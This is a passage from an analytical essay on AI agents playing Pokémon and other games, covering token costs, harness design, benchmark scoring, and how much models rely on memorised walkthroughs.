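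|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5, FireRed | $73.50 | 3.7 | 257 | Route 3, after the first badge |
| Fable 5, Sapphire | $93.87 | 4.7 | About 344 | Second gym leader |
| Fable 5, Team Rocket Edition | $113.44 | 5.7 | 461 | First mission |
| Kimi K3, FireRed | $16.60 | 0.8 | – | Viridian Forest |

Getting the first badge cost Fable 5 $50.23 in Sapphire, compared with $65.40 in FireRed. Each step cost 24% more in Sapphire, but Fable 5 took 38% fewer steps.

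Fable 5 wrote 80% more tokens in *Team Rocket Edition* than in *FireRed* but made much less progress. The extra output cost about $20, half the difference between the two bills.

New models don't always have cheaper tokens. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 costs twice as much* reports that the model's input and output tokens are both twice the price of Opus 4.8's. Fable 5 would have to finish a game with half as many tokens to cost the same.

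Costs can also rise by more than list prices do, because models divide text into tokens differently. In Synthorai's *Claude Fable 5* (2026), a test by a company that resells access to the model, Fable 5 split the same English text into about 45% more tokens than Opus 4.6. With the doubled price, the same text costs nearly three times as much. The difference may matter less in a game, where part of the input is images.

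Anthropic has since cut the price of cached input by 75% with Fable 5.1, then lowered all prices with Fable 5.2. With the same tokens, Hu's $73.50 run would cost about $58 at Fable 5.1's prices and $46 at Fable 5.2's. The Fable 5.1 cut applied only to cached input, so it helps an agent that re-reads a long history much more than someone who asks a single question.

Customers can also pay twice as much for input and output to use Fable 5.2's fast mode, which is up to two and a half times as fast. That could shorten a playthrough by days, but it wouldn't improve the agent's decisions. Anthropic's half-price batch service isn't much use for games, because it is meant for requests that can wait, and an agent needs the result of each request before it can send the next.

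A cheap model may also need more steps. In *Kimi K3 Plays Pokémon FireRed with Vision Alone*, Hu ran a model from the Chinese company Moonshot in the same harness. Each step cost 78% less than with Fable 5, but Kimi K3 took nearly 2,000 steps to get partway through Viridian Forest, which Fable 5 had reached by about step 700. Kimi K3's steps cost $16.45 in total, while Fable 5's run had cost $21.85 by the time it beat the forest's trainers, so the saving for similar progress was about 25%.

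Kimi K3 wasted about $2 trying to repeat an errand because, when it rewrote its notes, it left out that it had already delivered Professor Oak's parcel. It walked back to the first town and spent nearly an hour around the laboratory and the player's house before concluding, from the two Pokémon it already had, that the notes must be wrong.

**A better harness.** *Continual Harness* (Karten, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested this directly by keeping the model the same. Gemini 3 Pro played Pokémon Emerald up to the third gym with two versions of the harness. In the first, it had only screenshots, a text map of the area on screen and buttons. In the second, it started with the same information but regularly reviewed its recent play for signs of trouble, such as walking in circles or failed commands. It then rewrote its own instructions and notes and created or repaired programs and helper agents.

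The typical run cost $215 and reached 98% of the milestones with the simple harness, compared with $130 and all of the milestones with the self-improving one. The researchers ran each version at least three times, so luck is less likely to explain the difference than in most of these comparisons.

Much of the saving seems to have come from better navigation. At first, the routes from the model's own programs were nearly 50% longer than the shortest possible route, but the excess soon fell to less than 10%. The helper agents also saved tokens, because each received only what it needed for its job, about a tenth of what the main agent read.

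Weaker models didn't benefit in the same way. Gemini 3 Flash-Lite, the smallest model in the test, reached 20% of the milestones for $11 with the simple harness. With the self-improving harness, it reached at most 13% and cost about as much or more. A model has to be good enough to write useful tools before it can save money with them.

The cheapest complete run was Jev's playthrough of Pokémon Red, which cost $1.65. Its low cost was also mostly due to the harness, which left the model very little to do.

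### Who paid

Hu bought tokens at list prices, but most of the other reported costs are not what anyone actually paid.

CozyBlaze used a $200-a-month subscription, so the $571 for Portal is what the tokens would have cost without one. Whether a subscription covers a run can depend on the date. At launch, Anthropic's subscribers could use Fable 5 within their plans, with each use counting double, but The Decoder reported that this would end after June 22, 2026. A hobbyist who started a run a week later might have had to pay for every token.

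The Minecraft researchers work for Google DeepMind, which makes the model. They state that their figures are estimates from list prices, not the cost of running the model. Hershey works for Anthropic, which makes Claude, and the cost of the Claude stream is unknown. Zhang doesn't work for Google, but *Continual Harness*, which also covers his Gemini runs, thanks Google DeepMind for its support. It isn't clear whether that support included free tokens for the stream.

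Free tokens can also affect how a developer designs the harness. Hu had good reason to track down a mistake that added 24% to a bill, but a developer who never gets a bill might not notice the mistake or might not mind it.

It is impossible to say how much the cost of finishing a game has fallen since 2025, because the runs with known costs are of different games, or parts of games, and use different harnesses. Estimates from list prices can also follow different rules. Karten and colleagues counted cached input at 25% of the normal price, while Google Cloud now lists 10% for Gemini 3.1 Pro.

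A proper comparison would have several models play the same stretch of the same game in the same harness, a few times each. It would report the three kinds of tokens separately so that anyone could apply prices from any date. This wouldn't be very expensive. Anthropic's August 2026 price list still includes every Opus model since 4.5, all at half of Fable 5's price. If an Opus model used as many tokens as Fable 5 did, playing 2,000 steps of FireRed in Hu's harness would cost about $37.

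## What game benchmarks measure

To compare agents fairly, researchers build benchmarks that fix the game, starting point, finishing point and scoring before any agent plays. Runs that look identical under one kind of score can look very different under another.

### Milestones, completion and time

Most game benchmarks count milestones. Karten and colleagues divide the opening of Pokémon Emerald into 15 milestones, from the first town to defeating Roxanne, the first gym leader. They award one point for each, so an agent that reaches nine scores 60%.

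Milestones are rarely equally hard. Opus 4.5 spent 112,000 steps, nearly half of its run through Pokémon Red, looking for the key to one gym. That gym gives one badge, as does the first gym, which every major Claude model since 3.7 Sonnet has beaten. Two agents one milestone apart may therefore be an hour or several weeks apart.

*VideoGameBench* (Zhang, Griffiths and colleagues, 2025) instead weights progress by time. Its checkpoints are pictures of the screen at the end of each level or stage, taken from YouTube walkthroughs of each game. While an agent plays, a program turns every frame into a short code, and similar pictures get similar codes. If a frame's code is close enough to that of a saved picture, the agent has reached that checkpoint. The agent's score is the checkpoint's position in the video, so a checkpoint one hour into a ten-hour walkthrough is worth 10%.

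This is fairer, but it still measures difficulty for people. A person can cut down the tree outside Erika's gym in a few seconds, but Opus 4.5 walked around it for 8,000 steps.

A completion score records only whether the agent finished the game. It is easy to understand, and an agent must get past every compulsory obstacle to earn it. But Gemini 2.5 Pro's two runs through Pokémon Blue get the same score, although *Gemini 2.5* reports 813 hours for one and 406.5 for the other. Opus 4.6, stuck in the last cave, and 3.0 Sonnet, which never left the first house, are both scored as not finishing.

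In Pokémon, a completion score also depends on when somebody stops the run, because players can always try again. Opus 4.5 had not finished Victory Road when Hershey moved on to the next model, but it could have kept trying. The score therefore needs a limit on steps, hours or money, and a different limit can change the result.

Completion scores stop being useful once every leading model finishes. In October 2026, *SpeedrunBench* still cited ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar game-like environments, as hard to complete. The following month, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 scored 100% on it, according to ARC Prize.

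Only agents that finish have a completion time, so Karten and colleagues rank agents first by milestones reached. They then rank those that reached all 15 by time, and use the number of actions to break ties.

### What a single score mixes together

To win a badge, an agent has to see where it is, find its way around, remember what it has done, plan what to do next and notice when something has gone wrong. A serious weakness in any of these can stop it, and the score won't show which one was responsible.

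*VideoGameBench* tests models on seven named games, including Doom II, Civilization and Pokémon Crystal, and three secret ones, so that developers can't tailor an agent to the whole list. Models get only the raw screen image and a description of the goal and controls, and most of the games keep running while the model generates its response. In May 2025, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Pro shared the best score, 0.48%.

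Both models' entire score comes from the first checkpoint in Kirby's Dream Land, which is worth 4.8% of that game. They reached no checkpoints in the other nine games, so their average over all ten is 0.48%. In a version with three games that pause while the model thinks, the score was 1.6%, which is the same 4.8% divided by three. These models are now far behind the best, so the scores are mainly of historical interest.

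Gemini 2.5 Pro scored zero on Pokémon Crystal, although it finished the very similar Pokémon Blue on its stream that same month. The researchers attribute the difference to the stream's harness, which had special tools and which its developer changed during the run.

The written records of the runs are more informative than the scores, because bad navigation, bad vision and bad memory all produced a score of 0%. In a Zelda game, every model identified the door at the bottom of the screen, then kept pressing "down" wherever the character stood. In Doom II, Gemini 2.0 Flash used up its ammunition on an enemy that was already dead, while GPT-4o overwrote its notes on where it had been and went back and forth between the same areas.

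Simpler games can test these abilities separately. The same researchers built three, each with ten targets or levels. Claude 3.7 Sonnet clicked all ten targets and solved eight of ten mazes, but dragged a marker along a path successfully only once in ten tries. Gemini 2.5 Pro also clicked every target, but solved five mazes and failed every dragging task. One of the researchers completed all three games through the same interface, so the controls didn't cause the failures.

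Another way is to change the harness. *lmgame-Bench* (Hu, Huo et al., 2026) uses six games and a harness whose perception, memory and reasoning modules can each be switched on or off. If a model scores much higher once a program describes the screen in words, poor vision was probably limiting its score. Orak, a benchmark from 2025, covers 12 commercial games, including Pokémon Red, and is also meant for studying separate parts of the harness.

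This method can miss weaknesses that are masked by other weaknesses. An agent that can't see the door gains nothing from a better memory, but that doesn't mean its memory is good. The researchers would have to fix its vision and then test the memory module again.

A benchmark can also count particular mistakes. Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Mastering PokeGym*, use a three-dimensional game, Pokémon Legends: Z-A, and report how often the agent tried to move but stayed where it was. To rank different versions of an agent, they combine this with success and recovery:

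*score = ½ × success + ¼ × recovery + ¼ × (1 − share of wasted moves)*

Success is 1 or 0. Recovery is the share of wasted moves after which the next move was not wasted. A successful run scores at least 0.5 and a failed one at most 0.5, so success matters most, but an agent that failed after walking sensibly through the city still scores higher than one that spent the whole run pushing against a wall.

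Error recovery is probably the hardest ability to see in a score, because different models fail to recover in different ways. Karten and colleagues report that Claude models tended to follow a false note for a long time, while Gemini models went back and forth between conflicting goals. GPT models stuck with a poor plan for hours or days. Some of Alibaba's Qwen models kept recalculating the damage from an attack and rechecking whether water beats fire. These are general descriptions, not measurements, but they suggest that agents with the same score may need different fixes.

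### The PokéAgent Challenge

Karten and colleagues tested five models several times each on Pokémon Emerald, using the same harness, PokéAgent. They also ran a contest in 2025 in which teams could build whatever they liked. Of the 22 teams with valid entries, six reached all 15 milestones. The times below are in hours, minutes and seconds.

| Player | Time to beat the first gym | Method |
|---|---|---|
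| Top human speedrunner | About 0:18:00 | – |
| Heatz, first place | 0:40:13 | Neural networks trained from programs that a language model wrote |
| Hamburg PokéRunners, second | 1:14:43 | Reinforcement learning |
| Average human | 1:22:05 | – |
| Anthonys, third | 1:29:17 | Language model with A* pathfinding |
| Deepest, fifth | 2:04:29 | Gemini 2.5 Flash with pathfinding and a guidebook |
| Gemini 3 Flash in PokéAgent | About 2:24:00 on average | Language model |
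| Claude Sonnet 4.5 in PokéAgent | 6:25:00 to 20:45:00 | Language model |

Only the two teams that trained their agents with reinforcement learning beat the average person's time. The best entry in which a language model made the decisions during play took 9% longer than the average person. Gemini 3 Flash, the fastest of the five models in the researchers' own harness, took 1.8 times as long as the average person and eight times as long as the speedrunner.

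Anthonys and Deepest were both faster than Gemini 3 Flash in PokéAgent, probably because their harnesses closely suited this stretch of the game. Anthonys split the route into seven phases, each with its own instructions. Deepest gave its model a guidebook with advice to choose Mudkip as the first Pokémon, because water moves are strong against Roxanne's rock Pokémon. The guidebook also contained pictures of important buildings that are hard to tell apart from outside. These times therefore partly measure the teams' knowledge of Pokémon.

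Ranking the agents by steps instead of time changes the order, because the game kept running while they thought. Deepest came fifth by time but needed only 649 steps, the fewest of any agent, while Heatz took 1,608. Deepest averaged 11.5 seconds per step and Heatz 1.5. Among the five models, Gemini 3 Flash was faster than Gemini 3 Pro but used more actions. The number of actions is the better guide to which model chooses better moves, though time matters more to someone who needs an agent to react quickly.

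Claude Sonnet 4.5 also reached every milestone, so it would have the same milestone score as Gemini 3 Flash. It took at least two and a half times as long as Gemini's average and cost three to four times as much as the Gemini models. GPT-5.2 came between Claude and the Gemini models in both time and cost.

Claude Sonnet 4.5's slowest run took more than three times as long as its fastest, even though both used the same harness and covered the same short stretch of the game. This variation is another reason to doubt comparisons between the public streams, which mostly rely on one run per model.

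The Gemini models may also have led partly because this harness suited them well. Google DeepMind helped fund the project and Google Cloud provided computing, though nothing in the paper suggests that this support affected the results.

Karten and colleagues found that models without a harness made almost no progress. They wandered, repeated failed actions or got stuck in conversations. The researchers concluded that models need a harness with perception, memory, planning and action modules. That was true of the models they tested, but it is no longer true in general. In August 2026, Fable 5 beat the same gym leader in Pokémon Sapphire, an earlier version of Emerald, using Hu's vision-only harness.

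### What the contest's battles measured

The paper's most striking claim about game benchmarks is about its other contest, in which agents fight competitive Pokémon battles without exploring. Earlier work had found that 49 common benchmarks overlap heavily. Two underlying factors explained more than 90% of the differences among 83 models, and results on five benchmarks predicted the other 44 to within about seven points.

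Karten and colleagues added battle results for the 16 models that appeared in both sets, measuring each model's expected chance of beating a randomly chosen opponent. The same two factors explained only 27% of the differences in these results, and the researchers describe battling as nearly orthogonal to (almost unrelated to) standard benchmarks.

That description is too strong, because battling is partly related to other benchmarks, though it also measures something else. Ignoring sign, the rank correlations between battling and the other benchmarks averaged 0.45, and the highest was 0.77. A value of 0 means no relation, and 1 means that both tests put the models in exactly the same or exactly the opposite order. With 16 models, two unrelated tests would give about 0.2 on average by chance.

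The researchers did this calculation only for battling. The story game requires navigation and a long memory, which a battle of about 20 turns hardly tests, so the result doesn't necessarily apply to playthroughs.

The paper's detailed token and dollar figures also come from battles. Gemini 3.1 Pro ranked highest among the language models and cost less than seven cents per battle. GPT-5.2 came second and cost $1.25, mainly because it wrote about 4,270 tokens per turn, compared with 54 for Gemini. Claude Opus 4.6 ranked below both and cost 34 cents. Models evidently didn't need to think at length before each move to play well.

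### SpeedrunBench

*SpeedrunBench* rests on the idea that completion, though still hard for leading models, will eventually stop telling them apart, whereas almost any run could be faster. It uses nine games:

- the platform games Super Mario Bros., Super Mario Land and SuperTux
- the racing games Mario Kart 64 and SuperTuxKart
- the role-playing games Pokémon Red or Blue and Tuxemon
- the strategy game Civilization
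- the maze game Astray

Most tasks are short. In the platform games, for example, the agent only has to finish the first level. Pokémon is among the longest tasks, with 13 milestones before the first badge.

In live play, the agent looks at the current picture and chooses the next action or short series of actions. The table shows the three models that won the first badge in Pokémon Blue, with frames converted to minutes at the Game Boy's normal speed.

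| Player | Frames | Minutes of game time | Multiple of the record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human record | About 40,435 | 11 | 1 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 160,021 | 45 | 4.0 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 283,474 | 79 | 7.0 |
| Grok 4.6 | 477,140 | 133 | 11.8 |

Kimi K3 got stuck around the point where Professor Oak hands over the Pokédex. A milestone score would place it below the other three models but give each of them 100%, even though Grok 4.6 took three times as many frames as Opus 5.

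The human record is a demanding standard, since the average player took 4.6 times as long as the speedrunner in Emerald. If the gap is similar in Pokémon Blue, Opus 5 reached the first badge in about as much game time as an ordinary player. It may still have taken much longer in real time. In the paper's definition of a run, each action advances the game by one frame, so the frame count probably leaves out time spent thinking.

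In the benchmark's other main task, the model works like a speedrunner who studies old runs. It receives or creates a recording of which buttons are held down in each frame. The games are deterministic, so the same recording always produces the same run. In each round, the model edits the recording, the software replays it, and the model learns how many frames the character took to reach the goal, or how far it got if it failed. A model normally gets 200 rounds. The task needs no vision, so models that can't read images can take part.

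For Pokémon, every model started from Opus 5's live run, and none made it more than 1% faster. The paper puts all of them at about 395% of the human record, almost the same as the original run. The Pokémon results therefore barely distinguish the models, and because the benchmark's overall averages include these results, a weak model gets credit for Opus 5's play.

Recordings of button presses in Pokémon are probably hard to edit because an early change can affect much later events. Pleines and colleagues note that button presses influence the game's random numbers. Walking one square fewer in the first town could therefore change which wild Pokémon appear in the forest, and the same presses that once won a battle might now lose it.

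In the simpler games, the starting recording could be a disadvantage. DeepSeek-V4-Pro finished the first level of SuperTux in 1,918 frames when it wrote its own recording. When it started with a slow run of 9,498 frames, it shortened it only to 9,428. Four other models showed the same pattern, making small changes to the route they had received when they could have found a much better one themselves.

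Letting the models test up to 200 versions in each round mostly solved this problem. DeepSeek-V4-Pro started from the same slow run and reached 1,847 frames, within 7% of the human record by the paper's calculation. GLM 5.2 came within 3% of the record on a Super Mario Land level after about 220,000 attempts over 114 hours. These are good results, but the process is quite different from how a person learns a level in an afternoon. With that many attempts, the score depends as much on the number of tries allowed as on how well the model understands the game.

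The gains are smaller when the starting run is already excellent. GPT-5.6 Sol shortened an expert's 18,834-frame recording of the whole of Super Mario Bros. by three frames. In Civilization, none of the models improved on their starting point.

### Why benchmarks stop at the first gym

Both PokéAgent and *SpeedrunBench* end their main Pokémon task at the first gym. Karten and colleagues explain that this lets teams test ideas quickly and at a reasonable cost, and that the route can be extended once agents do well enough.

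Running five models three times each would cost about $1,000 if every run stopped at the first badge in FireRed, based on the $65 that badge cost with Fable 5. Playing the complete game in all 15 runs would cost about $11,000, based on the low estimate of $735 per game and assuming no agent ever gets badly stuck. Two runs of the same model can differ by a factor of three, so a researcher may learn more from a few short runs than from one long one.

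Short tasks make it possible to test whether an agent learns from experience, because agents can repeat them many times. Thirty complete playthroughs of Pokémon Red would take months. Epoch AI, a research organisation, uses a card game called Earthborne Rangers and limits each playthrough to the first five days of the game's story, which take people two to four hours. Agents can reach up to 21 objectives, and an expert human scores 20. The agents play 10 or 30 times, keep notes, and try to do as well as possible in the last fifth of their playthroughs. Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 scored far below the expert, and Epoch AI saw very little sign of improvement from one playthrough to the next.

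A benchmark that stops at the first gym leaves out almost everything that separated the Claude models. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the first on the public stream, won three badges, so a test of whether a model can win the first badge would give it the same score as Opus 4.7, which finished the game 15 months later. Opus 4.5 took roughly 230,000 steps before it got stuck in Victory Road, and it took about 162,000 of them (70%) in the Silph Co. tower and the Cinnabar mansion, which both come long after the first gym.

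Timing the early game would separate the models better, but an agent that starts quickly doesn't always get further. Sonnet 4, Opus 4.1 and Sonnet 4.5 all reached Celadon City faster than Opus 4, then got stuck in the same two places.

The late game is also difficult in different ways from the early game. Before the first gym, the world hardly changes, and the next task is usually nearby. An agent can win the first badge without facing anything like the mansion's switches or the overlooked Gold Teeth, and without weeks of its own mistakes building up in its notes.

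The gap appears in reinforcement-learning agents as well as language models. The agents that Pleines and colleagues trained covered only the early part of Pokémon Red and never tried to cut down trees or solve the later puzzles.

A benchmark that starts from saved games can test the late game without making agents play for weeks. PokeGym does this with 114 tasks in navigation, interaction and finding a target, each limited to 360 steps or fewer. A similar set for Pokémon Red could include the floor arrows in Team Rocket's hideout, the switches in the mansion and the boulders in Victory Road. Researchers could run each task many times to see which obstacles a new model handles better than earlier models.

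A saved game can't fully reproduce the problem, because the agent starts without a history. For example, it didn't pick up the Gold Teeth itself, and it has no misleading notes from three weeks earlier. Researchers could restore some of that history by giving every model the same old notes, with a few errors in them, and checking whether it corrects the errors.

Even without the notes, a saved game in Victory Road would let a researcher test whether poor vision stopped Opus 4.6 there, instead of repeating the 30,000 steps it took to arrive. The researcher could start the model in front of the same boulder ten times with the zoom tool and ten times without it.

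## How much of the play is remembered from the internet

Fans have spent 30 years writing walkthroughs, wikis and speedrunning guides for Pokémon Red and its remake. Language models learn from internet text, so their training data includes a great deal about the game. Researchers call it contamination when a model's training data includes the content of a test. A model that finished Pokémon Red by relying on memorized guides might do much worse in a game that nobody has written about.

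How much a model's memory of the internet helps it play depends on what it remembers. It could know the plot, meaning which goals come up and in what order. It could know places, such as where an item lies or which side of a city has the exit. Or it could know the solutions to individual puzzles, down to which way to push each boulder. A player who knows all three only has to press the right buttons, but one who knows only the plot still has to explore and solve puzzles. The models seem to know the plot very well, some of the places, and almost none of the puzzle solutions.

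### What Fable 5 knew in advance

*I replicated the vision-only Pokémon run Anthropic showcased* began as an account of a successful run. Fable 5 had won the first badge using only screenshots, and Hu was ready to publish. While preparing the logs, Hu read all of the model's reasoning and found that it included information that had not yet appeared in the game.

At step 78, just after choosing Bulbasaur as its first Pokémon, Fable 5 wrote in its notes that its rival would pick Charmander and challenge it to a battle. After that, it planned to go north to Viridian City, collect Oak's Parcel from the shop, and take it back to Professor Oak in exchange for a Pokédex. The rival picked Charmander on the next step. The shop clerk handed over the parcel at step 219, which was 141 steps after Fable 5 had named the parcel in its notes.

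The game was in Chinese, but Fable 5 used the English names in its notes and reasoning, including "Viridian" 304 times and "Brock", the first gym leader, 153 times. A literal translation of the Chinese wouldn't produce these names, so the model must have matched what it saw to a game it already knew.

Fable 5 also identified an opponent as the boy on Route 3 who is famous for a line about shorts, and tried to recall which Pokémon he had. This is weaker evidence, because Hu places it at step 1,725 but lists the first badge as won at step 1,785, and the game keeps the player off Route 3 until that badge is won. Either the log recorded the badge late or Fable 5 mistook someone else for the boy. The same list has the rival beaten by step 72, before the note about him, so the step numbers are only approximate. This hardly affects the evidence from the parcel, because its name can't have come from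 the screen.

Hu told Fable 5 not to rely on its memory of Pokémon games and to trust only the current screenshot and its own notes. Hu argues that no prompt can enforce this, because a model can't ignore what it knows on command. Even recognising a health bar requires knowledge from outside the game. The rule also had a gap, because Fable 5 could write something it remembered into its notes, which it was then allowed to trust.

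In practice, Fable 5 followed the rule fairly well. It treated what it remembered as a guess until it could confirm it on the screen. For example, it didn't act on the rival's choice until it had seen that choice.

Hu concludes that the model takes its overall route from remembered walkthroughs and uses its vision mainly for details, such as individual steps and menus. This is convincing for the order of goals but less so for navigation. After beating the trainers in Viridian Forest, Fable 5 took another 700 steps to reach the next city, most of them in the forest. It may have used some of those steps to train its team, but a model that remembered the map well should have got out sooner.

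For comparison, Hu uses the run of Pokémon Crystal in which Fable 5 never got across the first road. Fable 5 knew the name of the next town and the errand it had to run, but Hu thinks it remembered the game in much less detail. This is possible, but Crystal also has plenty of walkthroughs, and nobody measured how well Fable 5 remembered either game. In Sapphire, Fable 5 won its first badge in fewer steps than in FireRed, although Hu had changed the instructions by then. Quizzing the model about each game's maps before it plays would be a useful check.

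### What models remembered on the streams

The early Gemini run shows that a single remembered fact can save a lot of time. The player has to cut down a tree on the east side of Cerulean City to leave in the right direction. Gemini remembered this, while one Claude run from the same period ended with Claude searching the city's southern wall. Gemini also had a much better pathfinder, so remembering the tree is probably not the whole reason it got further, although some viewers thought it was.

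Later Claude models knew about the tree too. They mentioned roughly where dungeon exits are, where to find the items that teach moves such as Cut, and which floor of the Silph Co. tower has the Card Key. One viewer's account calls it the Secret Key, which must be a mistake because that key is in the Cinnabar mansion.

Opus 4.5 knew which floor the key was on but still spent weeks in the tower. Walkthroughs also cover the mansion's switches and the boulders in Victory Road, which held up Claude models for months. The models would have finished these sections faster if they could have recited the solutions.

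Many guides explain such puzzles with maps or pictures, which may be one reason the models didn't learn the solutions. Text instructions such as "push the boulder left" are also hard to use without knowing which boulder is meant and exactly where the character is standing.

What an agent remembers from the internet can also make it play worse. In Pokémon Red and Blue, guards block the way into Saffron City until the player brings them a drink from a vending machine. In FireRed, they want tea, which the player gets from someone in another city. *SpeedrunBench* cites a case in which Gemini 2.5 Pro expected to need the tea in a version that requires the vending-machine drink.

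Opus 4.7 mistook a Pokémon Center with a blue roof for a shop because of a similar confusion. In later games, Pokémon Centers have red roofs and shops have blue ones. Every model on the stream made this mistake when it first reached Cerulean City. Hu also ran a smaller model from Alibaba on Pokémon Crystal, and the model identified its location as Professor Oak's laboratory in Pallet Town, where Pokémon Red begins. In Crystal, the player can't get there until late in the game.

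So recall probably helped every model that finished a Pokémon game, mostly with working out what to do next. That is a real part of the challenge for a player without a guide. But recall didn't get the Claude models past the obstacles that stopped them for longest.

### Pokémon and Tuxemon

One way to measure the effect of fame is to compare a famous game with a similar one that few people have written about. *SpeedrunBench* pairs Pokémon with Tuxemon, a free, open-source game in which the player also catches creatures and uses them to fight. Ten models played both games, with the same number of attempts, and the researchers ranked the models by how quickly they reached the first gym.

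The rank correlation between the two games was −0.18, so the models' rankings on them were almost unrelated. All ten models improved at least slightly on the Pokémon run they started from, but four never produced a run that reached the Tuxemon gym. The researchers conclude that results on a popular game don't predict results on an unfamiliar one, and that this fits with models having read about the popular one.

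This is weak evidence, mainly because the models were editing a recording of button presses that already reached the gym, not exploring either game. A walkthrough is little help with that, since walkthroughs don't list which button to hold in which frame. The four models that failed in Tuxemon started with a working recording and broke it every time they changed it.

The Pokémon ranking also means very little, because all ten models finished within 1% of the recording they started from. Even if both rankings were meaningful, ten models are too few to measure the correlation between them well. A true correlation anywhere from about −0.7 to 0.5 could plausibly produce the observed −0.18.

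Besides fame, the two games also differ in their starting recordings, one of which may have contained more wasted time than the other. The best two models shortened the Tuxemon run by 6.9% and 5.9%, much more than any model managed in Pokémon, which isn't what one would expect if fame made a game easier. The benchmark also pairs the Super Mario games with SuperTux, a little-known game of the same type. In the main results, the runs closest to a human record were on SuperTux.

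Letting the models play Tuxemon live from the first screen would be a much better test, because they would have to find out where to go.

### ARC-AGI-3

A more direct test uses games that didn't exist when the models were trained. The ARC Prize Foundation, a non-profit that builds reasoning tests, made such games and describes the process in *ARC-AGI-3* (2026). Each game shows a grid of 64 by 64 coloured squares. The agent can use a few keys or click on a square, but it has to work out by trial and error what the keys do and how to win.

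The designers avoid anything a model could recognise from elsewhere. The games contain no words, numbers or familiar pictures such as keys and flowers, and they mustn't resemble existing video games or each other. The designers consider two games too similar if a single program that solves both is less than half as long as two separate solutions combined. The official scores come from games that the foundation keeps private, which ARC Prize says prevents models from memorising them.

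Ten members of the public tried each game, and at least two had to finish it on their first encounter. For each level that the model completes, the score is:

*score = (actions a typical person needs ÷ actions the model needs)²*

A model that takes twice as many actions as a person on a level gets 25% for it, and one that takes ten times as many gets 1%. The extra credit for using fewer actions than the person is limited, and later levels count for more.

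| Model | Date of score | Pokémon result | Standard harness | Harness that keeps the model's reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | March 2026 | Stuck in Victory Road | 0.5% | – |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | May 2026 | Finished Red | Below 1% | – |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | July 2026 | Finished FireRed | 7.8% | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | – | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | December 2026 | – | 49.8% | 97.5% |
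| GPT-6.2 Astra | December 2026 | – | 70.3% | 100% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | December 2026 | – | 81.2% | – |

The Decoder's *Even the latest AI models make three systematic reasoning errors* reports that the model that finished Pokémon Red in May 2026 scored below 1% on games that ordinary people can usually solve in a few minutes. At the time, this seemed to confirm the suspicion that the model's Pokémon play was remembered from the internet, since a model that could discover things for itself should have scored higher.

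But the official harness also contributed to the low scores, because it didn't keep the model's reasoning from one move to the next. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes the company's surprise that GPT-5.6 Sol could finish FireRed but do so badly on ARC-AGI-3. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and turned on compaction, the score tripled. GPT-5.6 Sol then solved all six levels of a game in which no leading model had got past the first on the official leaderboard.

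The Pokémon harnesses kept a model's discoveries in summaries and notes. The early ARC-AGI-3 scores therefore reflect worse memory as well as less familiar games, and we can't use them to estimate how much of Opus 4.7's success came from walkthroughs.

The September results make the same point more strongly. According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, the model scored 62.7% when it could keep only the notes it chose to write, and 99.9% when the harness also preserved its reasoning. It took fewer actions than the median human tester on 96% of levels. Constantin (2026), in *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model*, gives the harness the credit for the higher score. That seems wrong to me as a description of what happened, because

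 the harness contained no information about the games and only let the model keep what it had already worked out.

*ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) gives the latest scores, published on December 4. Claude Fable 5.2 has the highest score with the standard harness, 81.2%. A model would get that score by completing every level with about 11% more actions than a typical person. The newest models can therefore learn a short, unfamiliar game about as efficiently as people do, with no walkthrough to remember.

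Private games don't rule out every kind of preparation. *ARC-AGI-3* describes how its designers believe companies prepared for their two earlier tests, which consisted of puzzles with coloured grids. A company can train a model on huge numbers of similar puzzles, so that the private ones are no longer unfamiliar to it. As evidence, the designers cite a Gemini 3 model that was given grids of plain numbers without the colour code, yet correctly referred to 3 as green and 6 as magenta. It must have seen the puzzles or something very like them in training. The same could have happened with ARC-AGI-3 between March and September, although there is no direct evidence of it.

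Knowledge of a game can also come from the harness. Researchers built one after studying three of the public ARC-AGI-3 games. It raised Opus 4.6's score from 0% to 97.1% on a version of one public game but left it at 0% on another. Scores on the public games are therefore weak evidence that a model can work out an unfamiliar game for itself. In *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, Zeng, Wang and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.8 and Fable 5 write each game's rules as a program and test it against what happened in the game. The method is sensible, but the public games are easier than the private ones, and the team replayed any game that went badly and kept the better score.

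### Generated text games

ARC-AGI-3 games are short, so they don't test whether an agent can explore an unfamiliar world for a long time. *AgentOdyssey* (Zhang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) uses a language model to generate longer games with new places, objects, recipes and rules. The agent reads descriptions and types commands, so trouble interpreting images can't limit its performance.

To check for prior knowledge, the researchers also give each model a multiple-choice quiz about the game's world before it plays, and they discard games if models already score too high. In Remnant, GPT-5 got 36.5% of the questions right before playing and 71.3% after 500 steps with its full history available. A version of GPT-5 with no memory got 33.9% before and 32.2% after. The improvement must therefore have come from what the model learned while playing, which a Pokémon run can't show.

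Across six games, GPT-5 with its full history completed an average of 47.7% of the main story. It finished all 17 stages of one game in 192 steps, but only 2 of 21 in another. In Remnant it completed 3 of 24 stages, while a human player completed 9. Claude Opus 4.6 did best of the models in Remnant but also completed fewer than the human.

GPT-5 took 6,470 steps to finish Pokémon Red, so not finishing the story in 500 steps doesn't mean a model was permanently stuck. GPT-5 and Opus 4.6 are well behind the current models, and their results may be a poor guide to how Fable 5.2 or GPT-6.2 would perform.

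The agents left useful objects on the ground because the objects had nothing to do with the current goal, much as Opus 4.5 did with the Card Key. They also repeated commands that the game had already rejected, even when the error messages were still in their context. Since no walkthrough existed for these games, the similar failures in Pokémon probably have little to do with what the models had read.

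### Did Anthropic train Claude on Pokémon?

Besides including walkthroughs in a model's training data, a company could train the model specifically to play the game. When Opus 4.7 finished Pokémon Red, someone following the stream wondered whether Anthropic had done this, since the stream had become a well-known test and companies have an incentive to prepare for such tests. Another follower replied that Anthropic would have done it much earlier if it had wanted to, and that the improvement over previous models was gradual and similar to earlier ones.

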